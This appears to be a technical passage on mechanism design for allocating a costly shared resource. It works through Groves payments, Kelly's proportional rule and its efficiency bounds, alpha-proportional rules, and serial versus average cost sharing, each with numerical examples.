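The planner has little scope to collect less money while keeping truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Suppose it adds an extra charge g to user i's externality payment, where g may depend on all the reports. Truthful reporting must maximise user i's payoff both with and without the extra charge. If the functions are smooth, the slope of the payoff with respect to rᵢ is zero at rᵢ = θᵢ in both cases, so the slope of g must also be zero there. This is true for every possible θᵢ, so g can depend only on the other users' reports.

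Payments of this form, with any such extra charge or rebate, are called Groves payments. Green and Laffont proved that when users may have any continuous valuation, only Groves payments produce the optimal allocation and make truth-telling a dominant strategy. Holmström showed that this is usually still true when the planner knows more about the valuations. His theorem covers every set of valuations in which any valuation can change smoothly into any other without leaving the set. This includes all convex sets, such as the set of concave quadratic valuations. *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle* gives a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient and that also covers some valuations that do not vary smoothly.

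Gaps between the possible valuations give the planner more freedom in setting payments. Suppose θ is either 8 or 12, and user 2 reports 8. User 1 receives 2.67 units if it reports 8 and 5.33 if it reports 12. The larger amount is worth 10.67 more to a user with θ = 8 and 21.33 more to a user with θ = 12. The planner can therefore charge anything from 10.67 to 21.33 extra for it without giving either type a reason to lie. Under the externality payment, the extra charge is 16. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) uses this kind of freedom to find the mechanism that raises the most revenue while still choosing the best allocation.

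### Returning the money to the users

In the standard example, the planner has 16.67 left after paying for the load. If it gave half of this to each user, each user's report would affect its own rebate. A user could then raise its payoff from 16.67 to 17.13 by reporting 11 instead of 10.

Scaling the payments down to match the cost gives users a stronger incentive to exaggerate. A user who reports 12 would then get 19.16 instead of 16.67. *Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (Jacquot, Beaude et al., 2017) uses payments rescaled in this way as a standard of fairness for household electricity bills, under which each household's bill should be proportional to the cost it causes. A planner can use them this way if it already knows what the households need, but it can't use them to learn those needs.

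To keep truth dominant, each user's rebate may depend only on the others' reports. With two users, this makes it impossible to return everything. While the planner serves both, the money left over is

r₁r₂/3 − (r₁² + r₂²)/12.

User 1's rebate can depend only on r₂ and user 2's only on r₁, so their sum cannot equal the product r₁r₂ for all values of r₁ and r₂.

With three users it becomes possible, because each product involves only two reports and the planner can assign it to the third user's rebate. For κ = 1, the planner gives user i

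(4rⱼrₖ − rⱼ² − rₖ²)/24,

where j and k are the other two users. If all three have θ = 10, they pay 17.71 each, the load costs 28.13, and 25 is left over. Each rebate is 8.33, which returns all of it. The budget balances for any reports at which the planner serves all three users.

This works because the valuations and the cost are quadratic. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet credit this exception to Groves and Loeb and note that balancing the budget is often impossible otherwise. They instead propose what is now called the expected-externality mechanism, which requires only that truthful reporting be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

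In this mechanism, a user pays for the average effect of its report on the others, given their likely valuations, instead of the actual effect. The money goes to the other users, so the planner keeps nothing. For two users, one version works as follows. Each pays half the actual cost. A higher report also hurts the other user, who receives fewer units and has to pay half of a higher cost. If μ is the average valuation θ that everybody expects, the average harm from a report of r is, apart from a constant,

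μr/6 + r²/12.

Each user pays this amount to the other. When μ is 10 and both report 10, each transfer is 25, so the two cancel out. Each user pays 11.11 towards the cost and keeps 16.67, so the users receive the entire surplus.

Truth is now best only if the user's beliefs match those in the formula. If user i expects the other's report to average m, its best report is

rᵢ = θᵢ + (m − μ)/4.

A user with θ = 10 does best to report 10.5 if it expects the other user to report 12 while the formula assumes 10. Each user's best report thus depends again on what it expects the other to report, and this coupling, at 1/4, is twice as strong as under a marginal-cost price. If valuations actually averaged 11 and the users knew this but the planner did not, each user would overstate its valuation by 0.33.

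d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that the budget can balance when users' beliefs satisfy a compatibility condition. Independent valuations are the simplest case that meets it. With suitable independence, as Holmström notes, any payments that make truth a Bayesian equilibrium must equal Groves payments on average. The planner gains only the freedom to choose how payments vary around that average.

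### Answering queries instead of describing a valuation

A user in the standard example can describe its valuation with one number, but a factory that uses electricity in 24 different hours might need a long description and may not want to reveal that much. Some schemes compute externality payments from a single bid per user. Others keep the full valuation but let the user answer questions about it.

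In the system that Bergemann and colleagues describe, each company submits a software agent. The coordinator sends every agent a set of prices and a proposed plan, and each agent replies with the plan it prefers. The coordinator then adjusts the prices and the proposal. If the valuations are concave, repeating these steps leads to the optimal plan, and no company has to disclose its full valuation. Each company commits to its agent before the process starts, so the agent serves as the company's report, and submitting a truthful agent is a dominant strategy.

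When users answer the questions themselves, they can react to what they observe along the way, which weakens the guarantee. Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2013), in *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms*, study users who must divide a fixed total at the lowest overall cost. In each round, a leader announces a price, and each user replies with its preferred amount and what that amount would cost it. The leader then adjusts the price based on the gap between the total requested and the total required. It also calculates upper and lower bounds on the lowest possible cost, and stops when they are close enough.

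If users pay price times quantity at the end, a user can gain by deviating from the procedure. With Groves payments, following the procedure is nearly a best response if the others follow it too, whatever their costs are. A small incentive to cheat remains because the leader stops before reaching the exact optimum, but it shrinks towards zero as the leader demands more accuracy. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws*, a companion work by the same three researchers, proves that Groves payments are also necessary for such procedures, provided that the users' possible costs include all quadratic functions.

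The version by Tanaka and colleagues leaves out the W₋ᵢ term, so the leader needs only one run. Omitting the term doesn't affect truth-telling, but it does change revenue. In the standard example, the planner would pay each user 5.56 and also bear the full cost of 22.22.

To calculate W₋ᵢ for every user, a planner needs N + 1 runs, one with all the users and N that each leave out one user. In *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, Zhong and Angeli (2025) carry out these runs in parallel and find that this creates a new way to cheat. User j's answers in the run without user i affect only user i's payment, so a malicious user can make another user's payment enormous at no cost to itself. Zhong and Angeli show that in equilibrium all users but one would withdraw, and the remaining user would decide the outcome alone.

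Their remedy is for a central authority to check whether each user's answers across all the runs could come from the same convex cost function, and to penalise any user whose answers could not. The analysis covers users who choose their strategy before the runs begin, but not users who change it partway through. When users submit complete reports, this kind of cheating is impossible because the planner uses the same report in every run.

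### Avoiding N separate calculations

Running N + 1 optimisations can be slow when N is large, and Jacquot and colleagues call their rescaled bills "hardly tractable" for this kind of reason. In the standard example, a formula replaces the extra runs. If the planner serves everyone, user i's price curve is a straight line. It starts at κ(Σθ − θᵢ)/(1 + (N − 1)κ), the price without user i, and its slope is the price impact. The planner can calculate every payment from the sum of the reports.

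In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) find a shortcut for a harder problem, deciding the order in which a server processes requests to a large language model. Most major providers sell priority in two or three tiers at fixed prices. In the proposed auction, users instead bid how much they value moving a request from the back of a batch to the front. A request ahead of half the others receives half of that value.

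Suppose the batch contains three unrelated requests with bids of 6, 4 and 2. The server processes them in that order. The first request delays each of the others by one place, which costs their users half their bids, so its user pays 2 + 1 = 3. The second user pays 1, and the last pays nothing.

When several requests begin with the same text, the server can process that text once and reuse the result if it handles those requests close together. The auction therefore keeps such requests in groups, which may contain smaller groups, and uses the bids only to decide the order at each level. The group with the highest average bid goes first.

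The grouping also changes how the auction measures a user's effect on others. Removing a user's requests could change the groups, and the provider would then have to pay some users. Harris and colleagues instead keep the requests in the batch and set their bids to zero, which ensures that no payment is negative.

Setting a request's bid to zero lowers the average only for the groups that contain it, so those groups can only move back in the order. The algorithm looks up which other groups would move ahead of them and adds up the effects. This avoids re-sorting the whole batch for every user, which in the worst case would take time proportional to the square of the number of requests. Its running time is nearly proportional to the amount of text in the batch.

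In tests on a single Nvidia H100 chip, the auction increased the total value to users by 12% to 18.6% over the same grouping without bids, and by up to 100% when the valuable requests were related. The delay before a response began was almost unchanged. The auction achieved about 80% of the value produced by sorting purely by bid, but sorting that way made the average delay up to 12 times longer. Harris and colleagues generated the values artificially and assumed truthful bids, so the tests measure how well the auction schedules requests, not how people would behave. They also note that a user with a fixed budget for many batches may do better by bidding less than its true value in each.

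### Users who coordinate their reports

Externality payments make truthful reporting the best choice for each user acting alone, but users can gain by lying together. In the standard example, if both users report 9, each receives 3 units and pays 15.75, and its payoff rises from 8.33 to 9.75. They benefit because each user's report sets the price curve that the other faces. The surplus falls only from 33.33 to 33, but the planner's revenue minus cost falls from 16.67 to 13.50.

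The agreement is fragile because reporting truthfully is still a dominant strategy. If user 1 returns to reporting 10 while user 2 reports 9, user 1's payoff rises again, to 10.08. User 2 gets 8.00, less than if both had been honest. The users therefore need some way to enforce the agreement, such as a contract or the threat of retaliation in later rounds.

If the users can also pay each other, they can gain much more. For example, user 2 can report zero while user 1 truthfully reports 10 and receives 5 units for 12.50. Their joint gain is then 25, compared with 16.67 if both report truthfully, and user 1 can share that gain with user 2. The planner only recovers its cost, and the surplus falls to 25. Harris and colleagues leave a collusion-proof version of their auction to future research.

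## Asking each user for a single bid

Kelly's rule avoids the long reports that externality payments can require. Each user i names a single sum of money, wᵢ, and pays it whatever amount it receives. The planner then finds the load X at which the payments add up to the load times its marginal cost:

Σwᵢ = X·C′(X).

Each user's share of the load equals its share of the payments, so everyone pays C′(X) per unit. The right-hand side rises with X, so only one load satisfies the equation. The payments always cover the cost, because no unit costs more to supply than the last one.

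The rule is efficient if users are price takers, because each then bids what it would spend at the marginal-cost price. In the standard example, the two bids of 22.22 total 44.44, which is 6.67 squared, so the planner supplies the optimal 6.67 units.

### Users who anticipate the price

A user who bids more raises the price of its own units. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of marginal cost, ε = X·C″(X)/C′(X), which is the percentage by which marginal cost rises when the load rises by 1%. If total payments rise by 1%, the price rises by β%, where β = ε/(1 + ε), and the load rises by the remaining (1 − β)%.

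A user who receives a fraction xᵢ/X of the load also makes that fraction of the payments. If it raises its bid by 1%, the price therefore rises by β·xᵢ/X percent, and its allocation grows by that much less than 1%. Johari and colleagues show that, when marginal cost has no kinks, the bids form a Nash equilibrium exactly when

vᵢ′(xᵢ)·(1 − β·xᵢ/X) = C′(X) for every user who receives something,

vᵢ′(0) ≤ C′(X) for every user who receives nothing.

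In the standard example, marginal cost is proportional to the load, so ε = 1 and β = 1/2. Each user gets half the load, and the condition becomes (10 − x)·(3/4) = 2x. Each user receives 2.73 units at a price of 5.45 and pays 14.88. The surplus is 32.23, which is 3.3% below the maximum.

This outcome lies between those of the two earlier games with a marginal-cost price. A bid of w is a schedule that gives the user w/p units at price p. Near the equilibrium, raising the price by 1 reduces the user's amount by about half a unit, while it reduces a report's amount by a whole unit and leaves a fixed order unchanged. The price impact is therefore 2/3, compared with 1/2 for reports and 1 for orders.

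The intermediate schedule also makes each user's best bid nearly independent of the other's bid. User 1's best bid is 14.61 if user 2 bids 10, 14.88 if user 2 bids 14.88, and 14.80 if user 2 bids 20. A user can therefore bid nearly optimally with only a rough idea of what the other will bid.

An equilibrium exists whenever values are concave and marginal cost is convex, strictly increasing and zero at zero load. Under these assumptions, a user's allocation is a concave function of its bid, and very large bids are never worthwhile, so Rosen's existence theorem applies. The users cannot all bid zero in equilibrium, because any one of them could then buy units at a price close to zero with a tiny bid.

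The equilibrium is unique if marginal cost also has no kinks and its elasticity never falls as the load rises. If there were two equilibria with different loads, the price would be higher at the larger load, and β would be at least as high. Each user's condition could then hold only if the user's share were smaller there, which is impossible because the shares add up to 1 at both equilibria. Marginal costs proportional to a power of the load meet the elasticity condition, as does a cost proportional to the average length of a simple queue.

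A kink in the marginal cost curve can produce many equilibria. Suppose two users value every unit at 1, and marginal cost rises in a straight line to 0.6 at a load of 1, then rises almost vertically. Any division of that one unit that gives each user between about 0.4 and 0.6 is an equilibrium.

Karpowicz and Malinowski describe how users can reach the equilibrium when elasticity does not fall. The manager announces the price and the load. Each user works out how much it wants, allowing for its effect on the price, and moves its bid part of the way towards the cost of that amount. Karpowicz and Malinowski prove that the bids converge if users adjust them continuously. In the standard example, bids adjusted in steps also converge. If both users start with the price taker's bid of 22.22 and move halfway each round, their next three bids are 18.09, 16.41 and 15.63, approaching the equilibrium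 bid of 14.88.

### Why users can lose at most 34% of the surplus

Computer scientists measure this kind of loss by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the optimal surplus to the surplus at the worst equilibrium. For Kelly's rule with convex marginal cost, Johari and colleagues prove that the equilibrium surplus is at least 4√2 − 5, or about 65.7%, of the optimum, so the loss is at most about 34% and the price of anarchy is about 1.52. Their proof narrows down what the worst case can look like until it finds it.

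The first step is to find the worst-case valuations. The equilibrium conditions depend only on each user's marginal value at its current allocation, so replacing each value curve with a straight line of that slope, starting from zero, leaves the equilibrium unchanged. It also removes the extra value that users had from their earlier units, which was part of the surplus in both the equilibrium and the optimum. The loss is then a larger fraction of the remaining surplus, so the worst case has straight-line valuations.

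Next, they rescale money so that the highest marginal value is 1, and rescale quantities so that the equilibrium load is 1. Call the user with the highest marginal value user 1. The optimum gives everything to this user. At the equilibrium, where the price is p, user 1 stops buying at

x₁ = (1 − p)/β.

The others receive the remaining 1 − x₁ units. The loss is greatest when they are a crowd of tiny users. A tiny user has almost no effect on the price, so it is willing to buy units that are worth barely more than p. The equilibrium surplus is then

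x₁ + p(1 − x₁) − C(1).

The third task is to find the worst marginal-cost curve, which consists of two straight lines. The first runs from zero to p at the equilibrium load. No convex curve between these points gives the load a higher total cost, and the extra cost reduces the equilibrium and optimal surpluses equally, so the loss becomes a larger fraction of the optimal surplus. The second line continues from there with the original curve's slope at that point. No convex curve with that slope can be lower at higher loads, so this line makes the optimal surplus as large as possible.

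Only two numbers remain, p and the slope of the second line. The loss approaches its maximum as the second line becomes vertical and p approaches 2 − √2, or about 0.586. In this limit, user 1 receives 0.414 units, worth 1 each, and the crowd receives 0.586 units, worth 0.586 each. The total value is 0.757 and the cost is 0.293, which leaves a surplus of 0.464. The optimum also has a load of 1, but user 1 receives all of it, for a surplus of 0.707. In the worst case, the planner therefore supplies the right total but gives too much of it to users who value it less.

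If capacity is fixed and costs nothing to use, the bound is 25%, as Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004. In the worst case, which is similar, user 1 and the crowd each receive half the capacity, the crowd's units are worth half as much as user 1's, and the total value is 0.75 instead of 1. With rising marginal cost, the misallocation wastes slightly less value, 0.243 instead of 0.25. But the cost of 0.293 is subtracted from both the actual and the optimal surplus, so the waste is a larger fraction of the optimal surplus.

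The bound is tighter for a planner who knows the shape of the cost. If marginal cost is proportional to a power of the load, the largest possible loss is 7/27, or 25.9%, when marginal cost is a straight line, and it falls towards 25% as the power grows. In the standard example, which has a straight line, the worst case with κ = 1 has one user who values every unit at 10 and a crowd who value every unit at 6.67. The first user receives 4.44 units and the crowd receives 2.22, for a surplus of 37.04. At the optimum, the first user would receive 10 units, for a surplus of 50.

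### What a worst-case bound tells a planner

The bound holds for any number of users and any concave valuations, so a planner can rely on it without knowing anything else about the users. But it is a poor forecast of the actual loss, which in the standard example is 3.3%, about an eighth of the maximum for a linear marginal cost. With θs of 6 and 10, the users receive 1.09 and 3.18 units, and the surplus of 23.59 is 6.9% below the optimum.

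As with priced reports, strategic bidding mostly moves money from the planner to the users. In the standard example, the planner's revenue minus its cost falls by a third, from 22.22 to 14.88, and each user's gain rises from 5.56 to 8.68. The 34% bound does not measure this drop, which matters to a planner who needs the revenue to pay for something else.

The bound also assumes that marginal cost is convex, so it does not apply to the electricity supplier with one cheap plant and one expensive one, for example. In a network, the bound still holds if users bid separately for every link, but it fails if each user makes a single bid for a whole path, as Yang and Hajek (2007) show in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*. In one of their examples, one user needs every link in a chain, and each link also has a local user who needs only that link. Each link has a capacity of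 1. With 81 links, a unit is worth 1 to each local user and 9 to the long-distance user, so total value reaches its maximum of 81 when the local users get everything. At equilibrium they get a tenth of each link, and the total value is 16.2, or 20% of the maximum. When one local user bids more, the long-distance user receives less on every link, so all the local users benefit and each relies on the others to bid. Another of their examples, with two links, has no equilibrium.

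Which rule has the better guarantee depends on the assumptions. Sanghavi and Hajek designed a rule in which users pay what they bid, as in Kelly's rule, but do not receive shares proportional to their bids. For two users and a fixed capacity, it guarantees 87.5% of the maximum value, compared with 75% for Kelly's rule. Caragiannis and Voudouris compare the two rules for users with limited budgets in *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017). They measure liquid welfare, which counts each user's value only up to that user's budget. By this measure, Kelly's rule guarantees half of the maximum and Sanghavi and Hajek's rule guarantees a third.

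The 75% and 34% results also assume that users know enough about one another to reach a Nash equilibrium. *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (Caragiannis and Voudouris, 2014) derives guarantees for Kelly's rule with fixed capacity that also cover Bayesian Nash and coarse correlated equilibria.

### Charging users different prices

*Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2009) shows that, for fixed capacity, Kelly's rule has the best guarantee, 75%, among rules that take one number from each user and meet three conditions. The rule must charge everyone the same price per unit, let users obtain any amount at any price, and make each user's payoff a concave function of its bid for every concave valuation. All such rules divide the resource in proportion to the bids, so they can differ only in the price. Kelly's rule is essentially the only one that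 reaches 75%. A planner who wants a better guarantee has to give up one of the conditions.

One option is to stop charging every user the same price per unit. Maheswaran and Başar found a payment rule that keeps the proportional shares and has a unique, fully efficient equilibrium. In the simplest version, for one unit of capacity, a user pays B·ln(1 + b/B), where b is the user's bid and B is the sum of the others' bids (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, 2026). The marginal price of capacity is then b + B, which is the same for everyone, so all served users stop buying at the same marginal value, as efficiency requires.

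But the average prices can differ greatly. Suppose two users, with θs of 6 and 10, share a fixed capacity of 5.33 units. The rule gives them the optimal 0.67 and 4.67 units. The smaller user pays 4.99 per unit and the larger one only 1.58, because the larger user faces little competition for its first units. Together they pay 10.72, whereas the units would have cost the planner 14.22 at the standard example's costs.

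Caragiannis and colleagues think that a uniform price is important for fairness and regulation, and that Maheswaran and Başar's payment formula is too complex. *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation of a Divisible Good* (Yang and Hajek, 2006) studies a broader class of efficient rules that also give proportional shares and charge users different prices.

Charging each user a convex function of its bid is a simpler way to vary the price, but it doesn't improve on Kelly's linear charge. According to Johari and Tsitsiklis, Maheswaran and Başar showed that the linear charge has the best worst case among convex charges. In *On Revenue Generation When Auctioning Network Resources*, Maheswaran and Başar find that it also raises the most revenue when users are identical. A strictly convex charge also encourages users to split their bids. If a bid of 10 costs 100 and a bid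 of 5 costs 25, a user who can bid under two names gets the same share for half the money.

### Combining one-number bids with externality payments

Externality payments also charge users different prices, and a planner can calculate them from one-number bids. The planner picks a concave function such as log x and treats a user who bids w as if they valued an amount x of the resource at w·log x. The planner then chooses the best allocation for these stand-in valuations and charges the externality payments they imply.

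Users no longer have a dominant strategy, because their true valuations generally do not have the assumed form. But each can choose the number that gives its stand-in valuation the correct slope at the amount it will receive. If all users do this, the planner has the correct marginal values at the optimum and no reason to choose a different allocation. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that an efficient equilibrium of this kind exists for a broad class of convex allocation problems.

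With fixed capacity, there can also be very bad equilibria. Suppose that one unit is available, that it is worth 10 to user 1 and 1 to user 2, that both valuations are linear, and that the planner uses √x as the stand-in function. If user 2 bids 20 and user 1 bids 0, user 2 gets everything and pays nothing, since it displaces nobody. User 1 would have to pay at least 10 per unit for any of the resource, so it gains nothing by bidding. The total value is 1 instead of 10, and it could be even lower if user 2 valued the unit less.

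Yang and Hajek rule out such equilibria by assuming that each link has at least two users who need only that link and whose marginal value is unlimited at zero. These users always bid something, so nobody can get a link without paying. If real users do not meet this assumption, the planner can add two fictitious ones with very small valuations. Yang and Hajek also show that, depending on the choice of stand-in function, revenue can lie anywhere between almost nothing and what a uniform price equal to marginal value would raise.

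Rising marginal cost removes the bad equilibria in the standard example. A user who bids alone pays the cost of its units, so it can't keep the other out for free with a very large bid. Whatever the other user bids, each user pays the marginal cost C′(X) for the last small amount it buys. Each therefore buys until its true marginal value equals marginal cost, which is the condition for the optimum. With log x as the stand-in function, both users bid 22.22, receive 3.33 units and pay 18.81, and the surplus reaches its maximum of 33.33.

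### Making shares more sensitive to bids

A planner can instead keep the single price and give up the requirement that payoffs be concave. Caragiannis and colleagues do this with their α-proportional mechanism for a fixed capacity of one unit. Each user submits a bid bᵢ and receives a share proportional to bᵢ raised to the power 1/α, where the planner chooses α between 0 and 1. The price per unit is

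(Σ bᵢ^(1/α))^α.

Kelly's rule is the case α = 1. With α = 0.25, shares are proportional to the fourth power of the bids, so a user who bids 10% more than another gets 46% more of the resource.

When shares respond this sharply, users have less reason to hold back. At an equilibrium, a user with share x has a marginal value of

price × (1 + α·x/(1 − x)).

A user with half the resource therefore stops buying when its marginal value is twice the price under Kelly's rule, but only 25% above the price when α = 0.25. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the total value at equilibrium is at least

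(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)²

of the maximum. This guarantee is 75% at α = 1, 88.9% at α = 0.25 and 99.2% at α = 0.01.

No better guarantee is possible for this rule. The worst case again has one user with the highest marginal value and a large crowd. With α = 0.25, the first user receives two thirds of the units, worth 1 each, and the crowd receives the rest, worth about 2/3 each, so the total value is 8/9.

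The result is compatible with the 2009 proof that Kelly's rule is best, because that proof assumes concave payoffs, and payoffs may not be concave when α is below 1. Johari and Tsitsiklis had given the same family of rules as an example, but only for α of 1 or more, where payoffs are concave. Their formula for the guarantee simplifies to the same expression, which falls as α rises and is 55.6% at α = 4. Rosen's theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium without concave payoffs, so Caragiannis and colleagues construct a concave function of the allocation whose maximum is an equilibrium. They also show that the equilibrium is unique if values are increasing and differentiable.

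The planner gives up little revenue. With two users, or with any number of users who have straight-line valuations, the mechanism raises at least 1/(1 + α) of what externality payments would, or 80% when α = 0.25.

Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated users who learn to bid using Hedge, an algorithm that gradually favours bids that would have done well in earlier rounds. With five users, the amount anyone could gain by changing their bid approached zero. The choice of α made little difference to the total value when all users drew their valuations from the same range, but it mattered when one user valued the resource much more than the rest. With ten users and straight-line valuations, the average total value was 0.92 at α = 0.1 and 0.50 under Kelly's rule.

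A total value of 0.50 is too low for any Nash equilibrium of Kelly's rule. The high-value user's valuation was at least 0.9 per unit, so the 75% guarantee implies a total value of at least 0.675 at equilibrium. The learning users must therefore have spent much of the simulation away from equilibrium. The simulation is evidence that a small α helps while users are still learning, but it does not measure the difference between the two equilibria.

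The planner cannot simply set α to zero. In that limit the mechanism becomes a first-price auction, in which the highest bidders share the resource equally and everyone else gets nothing. Caragiannis and colleagues argue that with n users, the price of anarchy then jumps from nearly 1 to n/2. In their example, each user gets a value of 1 from any share of at least 1/n, so the maximum total value is n. Two users bid 1 and the others bid 0, so the total value is only 2. But these bids are an equilibrium only if each winner pays its whole bid. If winners paid 1 per unit, as the price formula implies, a third user could bid 1, receive a third of the resource for 1/3 and gain 2/3. Even so, equal shares among the highest bidders are generally wrong when users want different amounts.

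### The α-proportional rule with rising marginal cost

The guarantee for the α-proportional mechanism covers only fixed capacity. Caragiannis and colleagues suggest future work on budgets and more general limits on the allocation, but not on convex costs. There appears to be no published extension to convex costs.

The rule is easy to adapt. The planner can treat a bid b as a demand for (b/p)^(1/α) units at price p and choose the load at which p equals marginal cost. With α = 1, this is Kelly's rule. In the standard example with α = 0.25, the price impact falls from 2/3 to 1/3, each user receives 3 units, and the surplus is 33, a loss of 1%. This is only one example, and the worst-case loss could be much larger.

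The table compares the rules in the standard example. The last column shows how much one user's best bid changes if the other user bids 10% above equilibrium.

| Rule | Units each | Gain per user | Planner's revenue minus cost | Surplus | Change in best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's rule | 2.73 | 8.68 | 14.88 | 32.23 | +0.05% |
| α-proportional, adapted, α = 0.25 | 3.00 | 7.50 | 18.00 | 33.00 | +3.8% |
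| One-number bids with externality payments | 3.33 | 8.97 | 15.40 | 33.33 | −2.0% |
| Full valuations with externality payments | 3.33 | 8.33 | 16.67 | 33.33 | none |

Both alternatives with one-number bids waste less than Kelly's rule, but they require users to predict one another's bids more accurately. A planner whose users know little about each other may therefore prefer Kelly's rule despite its 3.3% loss.

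## Dividing the total cost among the users

Kelly's rule and externality payments both leave the planner with a profit in the standard example, but some groups have no owner to receive a profit. *An experimental study of serial and average cost pricing mechanisms* (Chen, 2003) describes ranchers in south-central Montana who share irrigation ditches and divide the upkeep among themselves. In a group like this, the payments must add up to exactly C(X).

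Each user orders a quantity, as in the quantity game, and the planner fills every order. A cost-sharing rule then determines each user's bill from the list of orders.

### Charging everyone the average cost

The simplest rule charges every user the average cost per unit, so user i pays xᵢ·C(X)/X. Harks and Miller (2011) show in *The Worst-Case Efficiency of Cost Sharing Methods in Resource Allocation Games* that no other rule recovers the cost exactly while charging everyone the same price per unit.

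In the standard example, the average cost is X/2. With Q for the total of the others' orders, user i's payoff is θᵢxᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − xᵢ(xᵢ + Q)/2, and its best response is

xᵢ = (2θᵢ − Q)/4.

When θ is 10 for both users, each orders 4 units, and the total load of 8 costs 32. Each user pays 16 for units they value at 32, so the total surplus is 32, compared with 33.33 at the optimum.

The users order too much because their bills rise more slowly than the total cost. One more unit adds 6 to a user's bill, made up of the average price of 4 plus 2 because the extra unit raises the price of the 4 units the user already orders. It adds 8 to the total cost, and the other user pays the remaining 2.

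More users make this worse. Ten users with θ = 10 order 1.54 units each, and the surplus is 23.67 instead of the optimal 45.45. As the number of users grows, the load approaches 20, where the average cost equals the value of a user's first unit and the surplus is zero.

### The serial rule

Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, propose a rule that protects small users from large ones. Suppose three users order 1, 2 and 3 units at a cost of X²/2. The planner works up from the smallest order:

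1. If everyone had ordered 1 unit, the load would be 3 and the cost 4.50. All three users split this, at 1.50 each.
2. If user 3 had ordered only 2 units, like user 2, the load would be 5. Going from 3 to 5 costs another 8, which users 2 and 3 split, at 4 each.
3. Going from 5 to the actual load of 6 costs another 5.50, which user 3 pays alone.

The bills are 1.50, 5.50 and 11, which add up to the total cost of 18. If users paid the average cost per unit, the bills would be 3, 6 and 9.

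If user 3 doubles its order to 6 units, the total cost rises to 40.50. Under the serial rule, user 3 pays the whole increase, and users 1 and 2 pay the same as before. Under average-cost pricing, the price per unit rises from 3 to 4.50, so users 1 and 2 each pay 50% more for the same number of units.

Some of the Montana ditches use a version of this rule. According to Chen, it divides the ditch into segments. All the ranchers share the cost of the first segment, because everybody's water flows through it, and only the ranchers further along share the cost of each later segment.

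If the cost is the total delay, the two rules also describe ways of running a queue. When a router forwards data packets in order of arrival, each sender's share of the delay is proportional to its traffic, as under average-cost sharing. Chen, Razzolini and Turocy (2007), in *Congestion allocation for distributed networks*, explain how priorities can produce the serial division. All of the smallest sender's packets go into the top-priority class, along with an equal amount of traffic from every other sender. The rest of the second-smallest sender's packets go into the next class, with an equal amount from each larger sender, and so on.

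### Solving from the smallest user up

Under the serial rule, a user who orders one more unit pays the marginal cost at a hypothetical load, in which everyone with a larger order cuts it to match that user's. The user with the smallest order therefore doesn't need to know how much the others want, as long as they want more. The user with the second-smallest order needs to know only the smallest order, and in general each user needs to know only the orders smaller than their own.

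If θ = (6, 10), user 1 has the smaller order, so its hypothetical load is 2x₁. Its best order solves 6 − x₁ = 2x₁, which gives 2 units. User 2 then solves 10 − x₂ = 2 + x₂, which gives 4 units. If users paid average cost, the planner would have to solve both users' conditions together.

This calculation assumes that user 1 knows it is the smaller user, which it can work out. User 1's best order is between 2 and 3 units whatever user 2 orders, and user 2's is between 3.33 and 5 whatever user 1 orders. Any order outside these ranges is dominated, meaning that some other order is better whatever the other user orders. Once both users rule out dominated orders, user 2 is certain to order more than user 1, so user 1's only sensible order is 2, and user 2's is 4.

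Moulin and Shenker prove that if marginal cost rises and users have convex preferences, as they do when values are concave, this elimination always leads to a single outcome, which is the only Nash equilibrium. They also show that no other smooth cost-sharing rule has a unique equilibrium for all such preferences. Average-cost sharing has a unique equilibrium in the standard example, but not for every set of preferences.

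The chain also helps users who respond only to the last round's orders. Suppose five users with θ = 10 each order 2 units and then all respond at once. Under average-cost pricing, their orders alternate between 3 and 2 units each and never settle at the equilibrium of 2.5. Under the serial rule, they all move to the equilibrium of 1.67 in one round and stay there.

Under the serial rule, groups of users cannot gain by changing their orders together either, as long as they do not pass units to one another. Average-cost sharing lacks this property. In the standard example, if both users cut their orders from 4 units to 3.33, each user's gain rises from 16 to 16.67. Two identical users already order 3.33 units each under the serial rule, because the hypothetical load equals the actual load and each user therefore faces the true marginal cost. The serial rule reaches the optimum for any number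 of identical users.

Side payments weaken the protection against coalitions. With θ = (6, 10), user 1 would lose 2.67 by cutting its order from 2 units to the optimal 0.67. User 2 could then raise its order to 4.67 and gain 4, more than enough to compensate user 1.

Large users can also gain by ordering under several names. If user 2 splits its order of 4 into two orders of 2, the planner sees three equal users and charges 6 for each order. User 2 pays 12 instead of 14, and user 1 pays 6 instead of 4. A planner who uses the serial rule therefore has to know which user placed each order. Chen notes that average-cost sharing is the only rule under which splitting or merging orders never helps.

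### Easier strategy does not guarantee more surplus

With θ = (6, 10), the serial rule produces slightly less surplus than average-cost sharing, although it asks much less of the users.

| Rule | Orders | Load | Bills | Gains | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 0.67 and 4.67 | 5.33 | – | – | 25.33 |
| Serial | 2 and 4 | 6 | 4 and 14 | 6 and 18 | 24.00 |
| Average cost | 1.87 and 4.53 | 6.40 | 5.97 and 14.51 | 3.48 and 20.55 | 24.04 |

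The serial rule and average-cost pricing waste surplus in different ways. Under the serial rule, user 2 faces the true marginal cost of 6, but user 1 faces only 4, so user 1 gets too many units. Of the 1.33 of surplus lost, 0.33 comes from the excessive load and 1.00 from dividing it poorly. Under average-cost pricing, the load is further from the optimum but is divided better, so 0.85 is lost from the load and 0.44 from the division.

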